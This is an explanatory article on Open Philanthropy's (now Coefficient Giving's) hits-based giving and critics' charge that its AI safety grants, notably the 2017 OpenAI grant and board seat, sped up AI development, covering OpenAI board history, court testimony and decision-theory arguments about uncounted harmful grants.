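# AI safety grants accused of speeding up the AI race

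## Hits-based giving and the charge against it

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser in San Francisco. It is the largest funder of work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. It practises what it calls hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because it expects a few very large successes to outweigh the failures. Critics accuse it of having sped up the race to build powerful AI, a race it worries about itself. They add that hits-based giving made this mistake easy, since a funder that expects most of its grants to achieve nothing may not look hard for the ones that do damage.

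### The money

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. Other donors have become more important. In 2025 the organisation directed more than $1 billion to causes ranging from malaria to farm animals, and over $200 million of that came from outside Good Ventures, as its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

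AI is taking a fast-growing share of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 update from the head of that work, reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

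Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that relies partly on guesswork from public information, puts its AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025, against $60 million for the next largest funder, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy. For 2026 it projects $1 billion against $350 million. The field is still small compared with other major philanthropic causes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) includes an estimate that donors gave about twenty times as much to limit climate change. In a field this small, the way one organisation thinks can shape much of the work.

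### Why speed matters

"Capabilities" are what AI systems can do, such as write working software or plan a laboratory experiment. Acceleration means making AI reach a given level of capability sooner. If a system that can run a research laboratory unaided arrives in 2029, and would otherwise have arrived in 2030, the acceleration is one year.

Speeding up AI by a year matters to people who expect the systems to be dangerous. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, lists the risks that most concern the funder: extreme misuse (a terrorist designing a pathogen, or a government making its own rule permanent), the loss of human control over AI agents, and change too fast for armies and institutions to react in time. Defences take time to build because researchers have to find and test ways of controlling a system, and governments have to pass laws. If the defences need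 eight more years and dangerous systems are nine years away, the defences will be ready with a year to spare. If the systems are then sped up by two years, they will arrive a year before the defences, even if work on safety continues at the same pace.

The funder has treated the matter as less settled than that. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its AI governance grants, raised it as an open question in 2020, in a passage that Berger and Oehlsen reprint. Faster development might raise the risk of catastrophe by leaving "less time to develop, test, and deploy" the solutions, but it might also improve the odds, because faster economic growth can make politics less of a fight over fixed shares. Better models also help safety researchers. Berger wrote in his letter for Coefficient Giving that advances in AI had made experimental safety work more tractable by early 2025. The charge against the funder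 therefore holds only if the harm from the lost time outweighs the benefits of better tools and faster growth.

### How the method works

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, set out its doctrine of hits-based giving in a 2016 essay, since replaced by a shorter page, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*. He wrote that the organisation would support even work "more than 90% likely to fail", so long as the expected value was high enough. A grant's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, with harms counted as negative.

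Both texts use the same example of two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

- Certain grant: 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented
- Risky grant: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500 deaths prevented

A funder that cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either. But if it makes any risky grants, it has a reason to make many. Ten of them have an expected value of 5,000 deaths prevented, but if they succeed or fail independently, there is about a 35% chance that all ten fail. With fifty grants, that chance drops to about half a percent.

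The example gives failure a value of zero, but the value could also be negative. Suppose the risky grant has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, an 80% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of causing 2,000 deaths. Its expected value falls to 500 − 200 = 300, and the certain grant is now better. A grant that causes those deaths is a harmful miss, meaning that it leaves the world worse off than if nobody had made it. Coefficient Giving itself gives the less dramatic example of an advocacy campaign so badly run that it sets back the policy it was meant to promote.

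Karnofsky's first reason for expecting risky grants to be the better ones in practice was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a single wealthy donor, paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success on that scale would make up for many failures. Karnofsky admitted in a footnote that survivorship bias might make the record look better than it was, because nobody had counted the failed projects behind each success, but he replied that he had drawn his cases from a fairly small pool of prominent donors. He also said that he had chosen them based on the size of their impact, "rather than on whether the impact was positive". One case was the long campaign by conservative donors to change the American legal profession. The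 successor page replaces that case with the polio vaccine.

His second reason was that philanthropists, though they have less money than governments or investors, don't answer to voters or shareholders, so they can fund an unproven idea and wait decades for the result. Coefficient Giving now adds that ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal usually have funding already, which leaves the strange and uncertain ones underfunded.

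The case for hits-based giving also draws on an analogy with venture capital. An investor who puts $1 million into each of twenty startups can still do well if nineteen go bankrupt and the twentieth returns $50 million. Public markets show a milder version of this pattern. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the entire net gain of the US stock market to 4% of companies. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of the funder's staff belong to it.) Karnofsky thought philanthropists could take even longer odds than investors because they don't need a profit. But the investor in the example can lose no more than $1 million on any one company. Much of the later argument is about whether a donor's losses are limited in the same way.

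### What the method gives up, and what it keeps

To leave room for hits, Open Philanthropy dropped several rules that most funders would consider prudent. Karnofsky tested each rule by asking whether it would have ruled out the biggest successes imaginable. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence before funding something, seek a high probability of success, defer to expert opinion, or expect to justify every decision fully in writing. It also would not put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles, since the people who knew a field best were often friends of the staff.

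Instead, he wanted deep knowledge of a field, few decision-makers, and grants to strong leaders with few conditions attached. That last preference fits what funders call general support, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. The number of decision-makers has since fallen further. In 2016 a grant formally needed approval from both Karnofsky and Tuna. Coefficient Giving reports that a typical AI or biosecurity grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grant's own investigator.

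Karnofsky saw that this would make the organisation look overconfident and underinformed, and he accepted some real risk that it would be both. His safeguards mostly concerned conduct. Staff should disclose their connections to decision-makers, seek out the best counterarguments and admit uncertainty, and nobody should use a bold idea to excuse deception or coercion.

The doctrine also accounts for possible harm. The 2016 essay tells staff to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and to ask "how much damage it could do if it were misguided". The answer was meant to determine how cautiously they approached a project and how much work they put into possible objections. Coefficient Giving now goes somewhat further, granting that nearly all ambitious projects carry some chance of a negative outcome and aiming for those "where the worst case is acceptable". It also suspects that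 its own estimates err towards optimism, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants. Critics would be wrong to say that the written method ignores harm, but they can still claim that staff applied this part of it weakly, or that a worst case is very hard to see from inside a small circle of people who agree with one another.

### Judging a grant

Nearly every dispute about these grants involves the counterfactual, a term from decision theory for what would have happened without the grant. A grant's effect is the difference between what happened and that counterfactual. If a laboratory receives $1 million in March and would have received the same sum from another donor in June, the effect of the grant is that the laboratory got the money three months earlier. Open Philanthropy already reasoned this way in 2016, when Karnofsky advised hesitation wherever another funder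 seemed a natural fit, because his organisation might then only be acting a little sooner and so have little impact. A funder that wants credit for the good its grants made possible has to accept blame for the harm on the same terms, and can decline both where somebody else would have paid.

The other distinction is between judging a decision ex ante, by what people could have known when they made it, and ex post, by how it turned out. The funder's first grant to the training programme now called MATS was $250,000 in 2019. The programme was then a side project of some students affiliated with a Stanford initiative, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and Berger counts it among the funder's most important grantees in his letter for Coefficient Giving. The grant was a hit ex post, but ex ante it was a small bet on a good idea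 with no record behind it, and it would have been just as reasonable had the programme folded after one summer. Hits-based giving depends on this distinction because a funder that punished its staff for every failure would soon have no staff willing to take risks. But a funder can also use the distinction to excuse bad judgement, by treating every poor result as bad luck.

### The charge

*Hits- or misses-based giving*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general complaint that a failed grant can hurt people who had no part in it, whereas a failed technology startup may only lose its investors' money. Its hypothetical example is a set of fifty biosecurity grants that produce two great successes, but also a public panic and a terrorist threat that the funders had not foreseen. The post concludes that "misses must be accounted for."

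Critics argue that the money, trained people and reputation a funder supplies for AI safety can also help companies build more capable systems sooner. They say a funder used to failure will count such a grant as having achieved nothing, or even as a success if the recipient thrives. The funder then overestimates its overall impact, which could be negative if the harm is large enough.

The charge combines two claims, that particular grants brought powerful AI closer and that the funder did not consider this danger when deciding to make them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a funder can weigh the danger sensibly and still make a harmful grant, or decide carelessly and make one that turns out well.

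Critics base the charge on three kinds of cases. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and gained a seat on its board. OpenAI has since become one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of the people Open Philanthropy had supported or consulted later founded or joined frontier labs, especially OpenAI's rival Anthropic. And in 2025 several staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress with Open Philanthropy's support, left to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate human work.

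## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and the board seat it bought

OpenAI was a nonprofit about fifteen months old when Open Philanthropy announced its grant in March 2017. The grant provided $10 million a year in general support for three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the organisation's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its reasons for the grant on a public page, which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. The page described most of OpenAI's work at the time as "advancing the state of the art in technical AI research". So Open Philanthropy knew that much of its money would probably pay for capabilities research.

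OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a partnership. Its staff then visited OpenAI's office and discussed the idea with OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs and safety organisations. Open Philanthropy chose not to restrict the grant to safety research because it wanted a say in how OpenAI was run. A restriction might not have kept the money away from capabilities anyway, since OpenAI could have moved its own funds from safety to capabilities.

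### Why Open Philanthropy wanted the seat

The funder thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but said "the case for this grant hinges on" the partnership, and above all on the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a leading lab that employed some of the best AI researchers and was trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, with a startup called Vicarious as a possible third. It expected such labs to determine whether safety researchers could work effectively in industry, to do much to make safety research respectable, and to help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close.

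The grant was far larger than the funder's others in AI safety, and the funder expected readers to be surprised. Within weeks, the blogger Hoffman (2017) questioned the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. The funder made the grant partly as hits-based giving. It also reasoned that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk. The funder doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it preferred being well placed to react over betting on one line of research.

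The forecast that OpenAI would matter a lot was a good one, but helping such an important lab could also do a lot of harm. The grant page lists the benefits of being close to OpenAI but does not discuss whether $30 million might make dangerous systems arrive sooner. On the page, Open Philanthropy says it expects continued AI progress to be good for society overall, with some risks from accidents and misuse. It also calls the page a summary and says its full thinking on the size of the grant was too hard to convey, so staff may have weighed the danger privately.

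Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to push for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research, which could advance capabilities as easily as safety. He did not expect much resistance. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement and described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", though it said differences might appear later.

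### The ties behind the grant

Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on the grant page.

The disclosure gave readers reason for caution, but it did not make the advice independent. Open Philanthropy had relied "in large part" on its technical advisers when it placed OpenAI among the leading labs. It did not say which advisers it meant, but at least two of them worked for OpenAI. Karnofsky had openly accepted this kind of risk in his 2016 essay. The advisers were right about how important OpenAI would become, but they were less well placed to judge impartially whether its leaders would welcome oversight.

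### Karnofsky's years on the board

The seat gave Karnofsky less power than the size of the grant might suggest. Under OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, a majority of directors could add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Karnofsky had one vote, and he could lose it if most of the directors wanted him out.

The board's membership changed often. Much of the history comes from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber pieced together from tax filings and archived web pages the day after Altman's dismissal in 2023. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's current list of directors.

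| Date | Directors | Directors who had worked for or advised Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | Karnofsky |
| March 2019 | 8 | Karnofsky |
| End of 2021 | 9 | Helen Toner |
| Early November 2023 | 6 | Helen Toner |
| Since September 2026 | 11 | Paul Christiano |

Elon Musk, who had co-chaired the board with Sam Altman, left in February 2018. The biggest decision of Karnofsky's time on the board came in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm. It said it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff. The nonprofit's board would control the new company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where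 investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Five of OpenAI's eight directors, including Karnofsky, did not work for the company. The voting rules look like something a director responsible for safety and governance would want. But OpenAI also committed to moving faster in the same announcement, and Karnofsky was on the board at the time. It is unclear whether he pressed for the safeguards, had doubts about the expansion, or thought both were sensible.

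The three-year grant ended in 2020. A reader commented on Loeber's timeline that the agreement on the board seat also lasted only three years. If so, Karnofsky stayed on the board for at least a year after the agreement expired.

Karnofsky's departure grew out of the relationships that had made the partnership easy to arrange, which Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017. According to *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a New York Times report quoted by Willison, Dario Amodei and other researchers tried to get the board to push Altman out in 2021, failed, and left to form Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, by then Karnofsky's wife, helped to start the new company. Karnofsky resigned that autumn, citing a potential conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy lost its place inside OpenAI. Loeber could find no announcement of the resignation and no exact date.

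### Helen Toner and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Toner joined the board on September 8, 2021. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. OpenAI (2021) mentioned her Open Philanthropy job when it announced her appointment but did not present her as the funder's representative. Because she arrived just as Karnofsky was leaving, Loeber inferred that he had picked her. That is plausible, but even if Karnofsky recommended her, the other directors had to agree, and her duties as a director were to OpenAI.

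Loeber also noted that Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had largely funded. He thought this made their votes too predictable. The overlap suggests that Open Philanthropy's ideas influenced the board through more than one seat, although two people who share a worry about AI may vote alike without anyone directing them.

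Three directors left in the first seven months of 2023, and the board could not agree on replacements. The six remaining directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. On November 17, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board.

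Toner's vote may have been decisive, depending on who would otherwise have held her seat. If an ally of Altman had held it and everyone else had voted as they did, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. If the seat had been empty, the motion would have passed three to two. Open Philanthropy no longer had any evident control over the seat by then.

Altman came back five days later. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and on employees who could leave. *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* credits Microsoft and the employees with forcing his return. Toner and McCauley resigned, and D'Angelo stayed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, Piedmont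 Exedra reported.

Toner denied at the time that these events were a fight over AI safety, as people often describe them. She told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had lost trust in Altman and meant to strengthen OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). The two explanations are related, because a board can't oversee safety if it doesn't believe what the chief executive tells it.

### What the court records add

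Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026), and the jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). During the case, several former directors and executives testified under oath about how the board had worked.

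Toner and McCauley's testimony suggests that a board seat did not guarantee good information. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and described lies and resistance to oversight. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

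Toner and McCauley had an obvious interest in justifying the dismissal. Sutskever's testimony is useful partly because it counts against both Altman and the board. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 1, 2025, covers a 52-page memo he sent to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo before the vote, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". But he also admitted that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked her stories with the other people they named. One accusation concerned the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He called the board's process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

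In the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, its link to Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. She then asked about an article Toner had published in October 2023, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and had at one point supported removing her.

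Sutskever also described a proposal, made on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first. He opposed the idea and recalled Toner as its strongest supporter on the board. The talks ended quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

OpenAI had said in 2019 that it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, and its staff were threatening to walk out. Both were reasons to consider a merger, though someone suspicious of the funder could see a network of friends trying to take over a rival. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection to Open Philanthropy, and nothing he said shows that the funder or Karnofsky took part. But his testimony shows that the old ties gave OpenAI's lawyers an easy way to question Toner's motives two years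 later.

### Control after the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company and leave the nonprofit with no more power than a minority shareholder, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the plan. Under the version OpenAI completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, instead appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

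The attorneys general of California and Delaware won these terms. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that they also secured a safety committee that can veto the release of any model. By then nobody on the board had come from Open Philanthropy, so little of this can be credited directly to the seat. The attorneys general had legal authority over the charity, and neither a chief executive nor a staff revolt could remove them.

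In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, who was named in the 2017 disclosures, to its board and to the safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. The appointment makes Open Philanthropy's early judgement of him look good, but it did not depend on the 2017 grant in any obvious way.

### How much the seat achieved

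OpenAI took up some of what Karnofsky had planned to argue for. By March 2019 it had about 100 employees, working mainly on capabilities, safety and policy. But Amodei and Christiano were already there when the grant was announced, and OpenAI had asked for money for safety research before anyone offered Karnofsky a seat. OpenAI would probably have had a safety team without him. He may have made the team larger or protected it when money was tight, but a weekly visitor without a board seat could have done much of that in conversation.

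That sort of influence is very hard to see from outside. Directors deliberate in private, and a chief executive who was persuaded to adopt a policy behaves much like one who always favoured it. Some of a director's best work may be stopping bad ideas before they become policy. The lawsuit provides limited evidence because the lawyers asked mostly about the 2023 dismissal and much less about Karnofsky's years as a director. Toner's complaint about ChatGPT, for example, concerns a launch a year after Karnofsky left the board.

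The events of 2023 are better documented, and they count against the strategy. Directors who cared about safety used their strongest power and lost within a week. Perhaps a more experienced board would have prepared its case, lined up a successor and won Microsoft's support first. But the seat could not give them computing power or the staff's loyalty, and OpenAI's turn to investors in 2019 had made both more important.

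On the public evidence, Open Philanthropy got access to OpenAI, one board vote for about four years, and possibly a hand in choosing the next director. It is hard to identify a decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was on the board, though Open Philanthropy had planned to look for such "concrete differences" in its own reviews. If that influence was slight, the charge against the grant is stronger, because Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by the influence it would bring, and the $30 million was general support for a lab that mostly did capabilities research.

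## The critics' case that harmful outcomes are left out of the sum

A venture capitalist who put $30 million into a startup in 2017 could lose at most $30 million. If the startup's product hurt people, the harm might barely affect the investor's returns. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI had no such limit on its losses, because a philanthropist sets out to improve the world and any damage a grant does counts against it. The damage from bringing dangerous AI closer could be many thousands of times the cost of the grant.

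This difference changes how attractive a gamble is. Suppose a $1 million project is equally likely to create $100 million in value or destroy $100 million. An investor who could capture the whole gain would make $99 million half the time and lose $1 million half the time, for an expected profit of $49 million. A philanthropist who counts everyone's gains and losses would expect them to cancel out, for a net loss of the $1 million spent. If both outcomes double in size, the investor's expected profit rises to $99 million, while the philanthropist's expected loss stays the same. So investors can seek out extreme outcomes for their own sake, but a philanthropist first needs some reason to think the good extremes are more likely or larger than the bad ones.

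The funder's comparison with venture capital works well enough for research on a malaria drug, where failure usually leaves patients no worse off. It is weakest for AI, because a lab important enough to make AI much safer could also make it much more dangerous.

### Ten grants, one of them harmful

In June 2017, three months after Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky told an audience in San Francisco that a hits-based funder might make ten grants and be "totally fine with failing to have any impact" in nine of them, according to a transcript from Open Philanthropy (2017). Sympathetic readers already understood hits-based giving this way. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Wildeford, 2016) described it as accepting that 90% of grants have zero impact, and Wildeford offered $1,500 towards a study of how often hits occur.

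Suppose a funder makes ten grants. One does 100 units of good, eight have no effect, and the last does 150 units of harm. The total is −50, so the world would have been better off without the ten grants. But if the funder records the harmful grant as having no impact, the total comes to +100.

The figure of −150 would itself be a guess, and the verdict on the whole portfolio depends on it:

| Value given to the tenth grant | Total for all ten |
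|---|---|
| 0 | +100 |
| −50 | +50 |
| −100 | 0 |
| −150 | −50 |
| −300 | −200 |

For a grant to an AI lab, the funder would have to estimate how many weeks sooner the money will bring dangerous systems, and how much harm each lost week does. Either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true harm is a tenth of what the funder estimated, the tenth grant is worth −15 and the portfolio totals +85. If the harm is ten times the estimate, the portfolio totals −1,400.

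The funder could also mistake a harmful grant for a success because the recipient grew rich and famous. If it recorded a grant worth −150 as +150, it would report a total of +250. OpenAI is the obvious candidate for this mistake, since Open Philanthropy bet that it would become important and it did. But a critic who records −150 without evidence is no more justified than a funder who records 0. The example shows that one harmful grant can outweigh a great success, but it isn't evidence that any real grant has done so.

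### Where harm enters the doctrine

The doctrine tells staff to weigh a project's worst plausible case, so it would be an overstatement to say that it ignores harm. The better criticism is that the worst case affected only how carefully staff checked a project. In the 2016 essay from Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that a project's best plausible case "can serve as a proxy for importance", and that his organisation had mostly judged importance that way. A staff member could follow this advice conscientiously, spend months on the counterarguments, and approve the grant without subtracting anything for the harm it might do.

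The current wording is stricter. Read literally, it requires the worst case to be acceptable. That would probably have ruled out the OpenAI grant, since the worst plausible result of helping a lab build transformative AI is a catastrophe. Staff could fairly reply that one donor's money changes the odds of that catastrophe only slightly, but that reply depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows well.

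Harm is harder to find in the funder's accounts of how grants turned out. Coefficient Giving asks its grant investigators to forecast the odds of success and tracks those forecasts, but its page on the method mentions no matching forecast of harm. The same page lists some disappointments. Research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes, has advanced the science of fighting malaria but hasn't yet saved lives. Advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 began well, but most of the proposed public money never came. Many scientific projects finished without advancing their field. All of these grants achieved less than the funder hoped, without making anything worse. It would be remarkable if an organisation that seeks out controversial causes and has given away billions of dollars had never made a grant that did serious damage, though it is possible.

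### How a harmful grant could get through

A funder can approve harmful grants without being careless, by choosing the proposals that look best. Suppose staff receive a hundred proposals, each slightly harmful, with a true value of −2. The evidence is thin, so every estimate is off by 10, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. About fifty proposals then appear to be worth +8, and the other fifty −12. The staff fund the fifty that look good, and every one of them does harm. The errors balance out across the hundred proposals, but the funder has paid only for the ones it overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

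With better evidence, the staff would have funded none of the proposals. If the estimates had been wrong by only 1, the proposals would have appeared to be worth −1 or −3. A funder that doesn't require strong evidence is therefore more exposed to the problem. Real pools of proposals also contain good projects, and a funder can protect itself by marking down its least certain estimates. Coefficient Giving's wariness of its own optimism provides some of this protection, but the curse affects even estimates that aren't optimistic to begin with.

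The problem gets worse when there are several funders. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered agents who all want the common good and can each launch the same initiative alone. If each acts on its own judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should, because the most optimistic agent in effect decides for everyone. Suppose five funders look at a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten funders it is about 65%. If the five had to decide by majority vote, the chance would fall below 1%.

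Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages anyone from going ahead alone, and consider three ways to apply it. Hits-based giving encourages the opposite. Karnofsky's ideal grant might sound "strange, counterintuitive or unattractive" at first, and few other people would appreciate it. Coefficient Giving warns that consensus filters out unusual ideas, although it would also filter out the terrible ones. Coefficient Giving also mentions a grant that it took from proposal to approval in three days.

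Karnofsky saw part of this danger. He warned that a funder with only a superficial understanding of a field could back projects that others had turned down "for good reasons", and he relied on well-informed staff to avoid this. He also said he preferred a world where people pursue the ideas that excite them, and the better ones gain support as they prove their worth, to one where everyone has to agree beforehand. That approach works well when a bad idea fades for lack of results, but badly when the idea does damage first.

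The unilateralist's curse doesn't fit the OpenAI grant well. OpenAI had already been running for over a year on other people's money, so Open Philanthropy was hardly the only willing donor. The curse may describe the labs better than their funder. If several companies can each train a dangerous system, and one of them wrongly decides that it is safe, the others' caution doesn't help much.

### Fowler's argument for excluding the people responsible

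The best-known attempt to turn the OpenAI grant into a charge against particular people came in 2024 from Stephen Fowler, in a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He admitted that he had no knowledge of how Open Philanthropy worked internally. His argument has three premises:

1. OpenAI is clearly not putting safety ahead of capabilities research as it should.
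2. This was the default outcome, because companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power.
3. Decision-makers who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have no skin in the game.

He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be "allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future", and that outsiders might need to re-examine every major decision those people had helped make. He named Karnofsky and Christiano, and quoted Open Philanthropy's disclosure of their personal ties.

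OpenAI's conduct in 2024 alone can't show that a decision in 2017 was bad, so the critics' argument depends mostly on the claim about defaults. Fowler later clarified that people should distrust altruistic promises when they are hard to enforce and breaking them will be extremely profitable. This clarification helps the argument because OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017 and had no profits to turn down. Its leaders could still come to want money and power, and the strength of its mission depended on who could enforce it. State attorneys general did enforce part of it, but not until 2025, eight years after the grant.

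Fowler's premises do not fully support the conclusion. If OpenAI was likely to drift away from safety, that was a reason to distrust it, but also a reason to want a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy could agree that OpenAI would probably drift without intervention and say that it was paying for a chance to prevent that. Fowler therefore has to show that the seat had too little chance of working, and that Open Philanthropy should have known this.

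Critics also need to justify the penalty itself. Defenders of the funder reply that punishing people for failed bets would discourage them from making good ones. Fowler's rule would apply to advisers as well as decision-makers, so it would have kept Christiano, one of the advisers, off OpenAI's safety committee.

### The case against inside influence

Some critics of the labs think that commercial incentives will defeat any attempt to improve them from within. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post about working at AI companies, gives three examples of labs changing under competitive pressure. DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google research group, to do more commercially useful work. OpenAI set up a company and partnered with Microsoft to release ChatGPT. Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. Managers can order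 safety researchers to do work they never agreed to do, and dismiss them if they refuse. Long hours among well-paid colleagues also make it hard to keep an independent view of the risks.

A director has more protection than an employee because no manager can dismiss a director. But OpenAI's board came under the same pressure in 2023, when it dismissed Altman and the company's dependence on Microsoft and its own staff led to his reinstatement. A lab that wants to train the best models needs expensive computing power, so it needs investors, who expect products. A seat on the lab's board is worth having because the lab is at the front, but directors who object have to threaten the funding that keeps it there.

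This is a good explanation of why inside influence is hard, but three labs becoming more commercial doesn't prove that it always fails. Critics can be right even if it sometimes works. Suppose that steering OpenAI towards safety would have been worth 1,000 units, and that the grant did 30 units of harm by helping the lab advance. The grant's expected value is 50 − 30 = +20 if the chance of success was 5%, but 20 − 30 = −10 if it was 2%. The critics are right in this example if the chance was below 3%, and few people could claim to tell 2% from 5% in 2017.

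A funder's endorsement might also do harm, in addition to its money. *Why I think it's net harmful* accuses labs of "safety-washing", or looking serious about safety to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Fowler suspected that Open Philanthropy's partnership helped OpenAI in this way and led people to take jobs there. A respected funder's endorsement could help a young lab more than its money does, although the effect of an endorsement is even harder to measure.

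In another post, Fowler extends this worry from the labs' funding to safety research itself. He argues that the word "safety" misleads people. Someone worried about extinction may think that safety researchers are trying to prevent it, when many of them are making today's chatbots behave. Well-behaved chatbots sell better, which attracts investment and brings more powerful systems closer. He doubts that the same methods will control much more capable AI. He imagines silicon-based aliens who learn to steer single-celled organisms with sugar, and asks whether they could then expect to control humans by spreading sugar on the ground.

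If Fowler is right, the ten-grant example makes the funder's record look too good, because many ordinary safety grants would also do harm that isn't counted. But he doesn't show that they do. He rightly says nobody has proved that current methods will work on much more powerful systems, but that doesn't mean they will fail, and research that makes a product easier to sell may still make it less dangerous.

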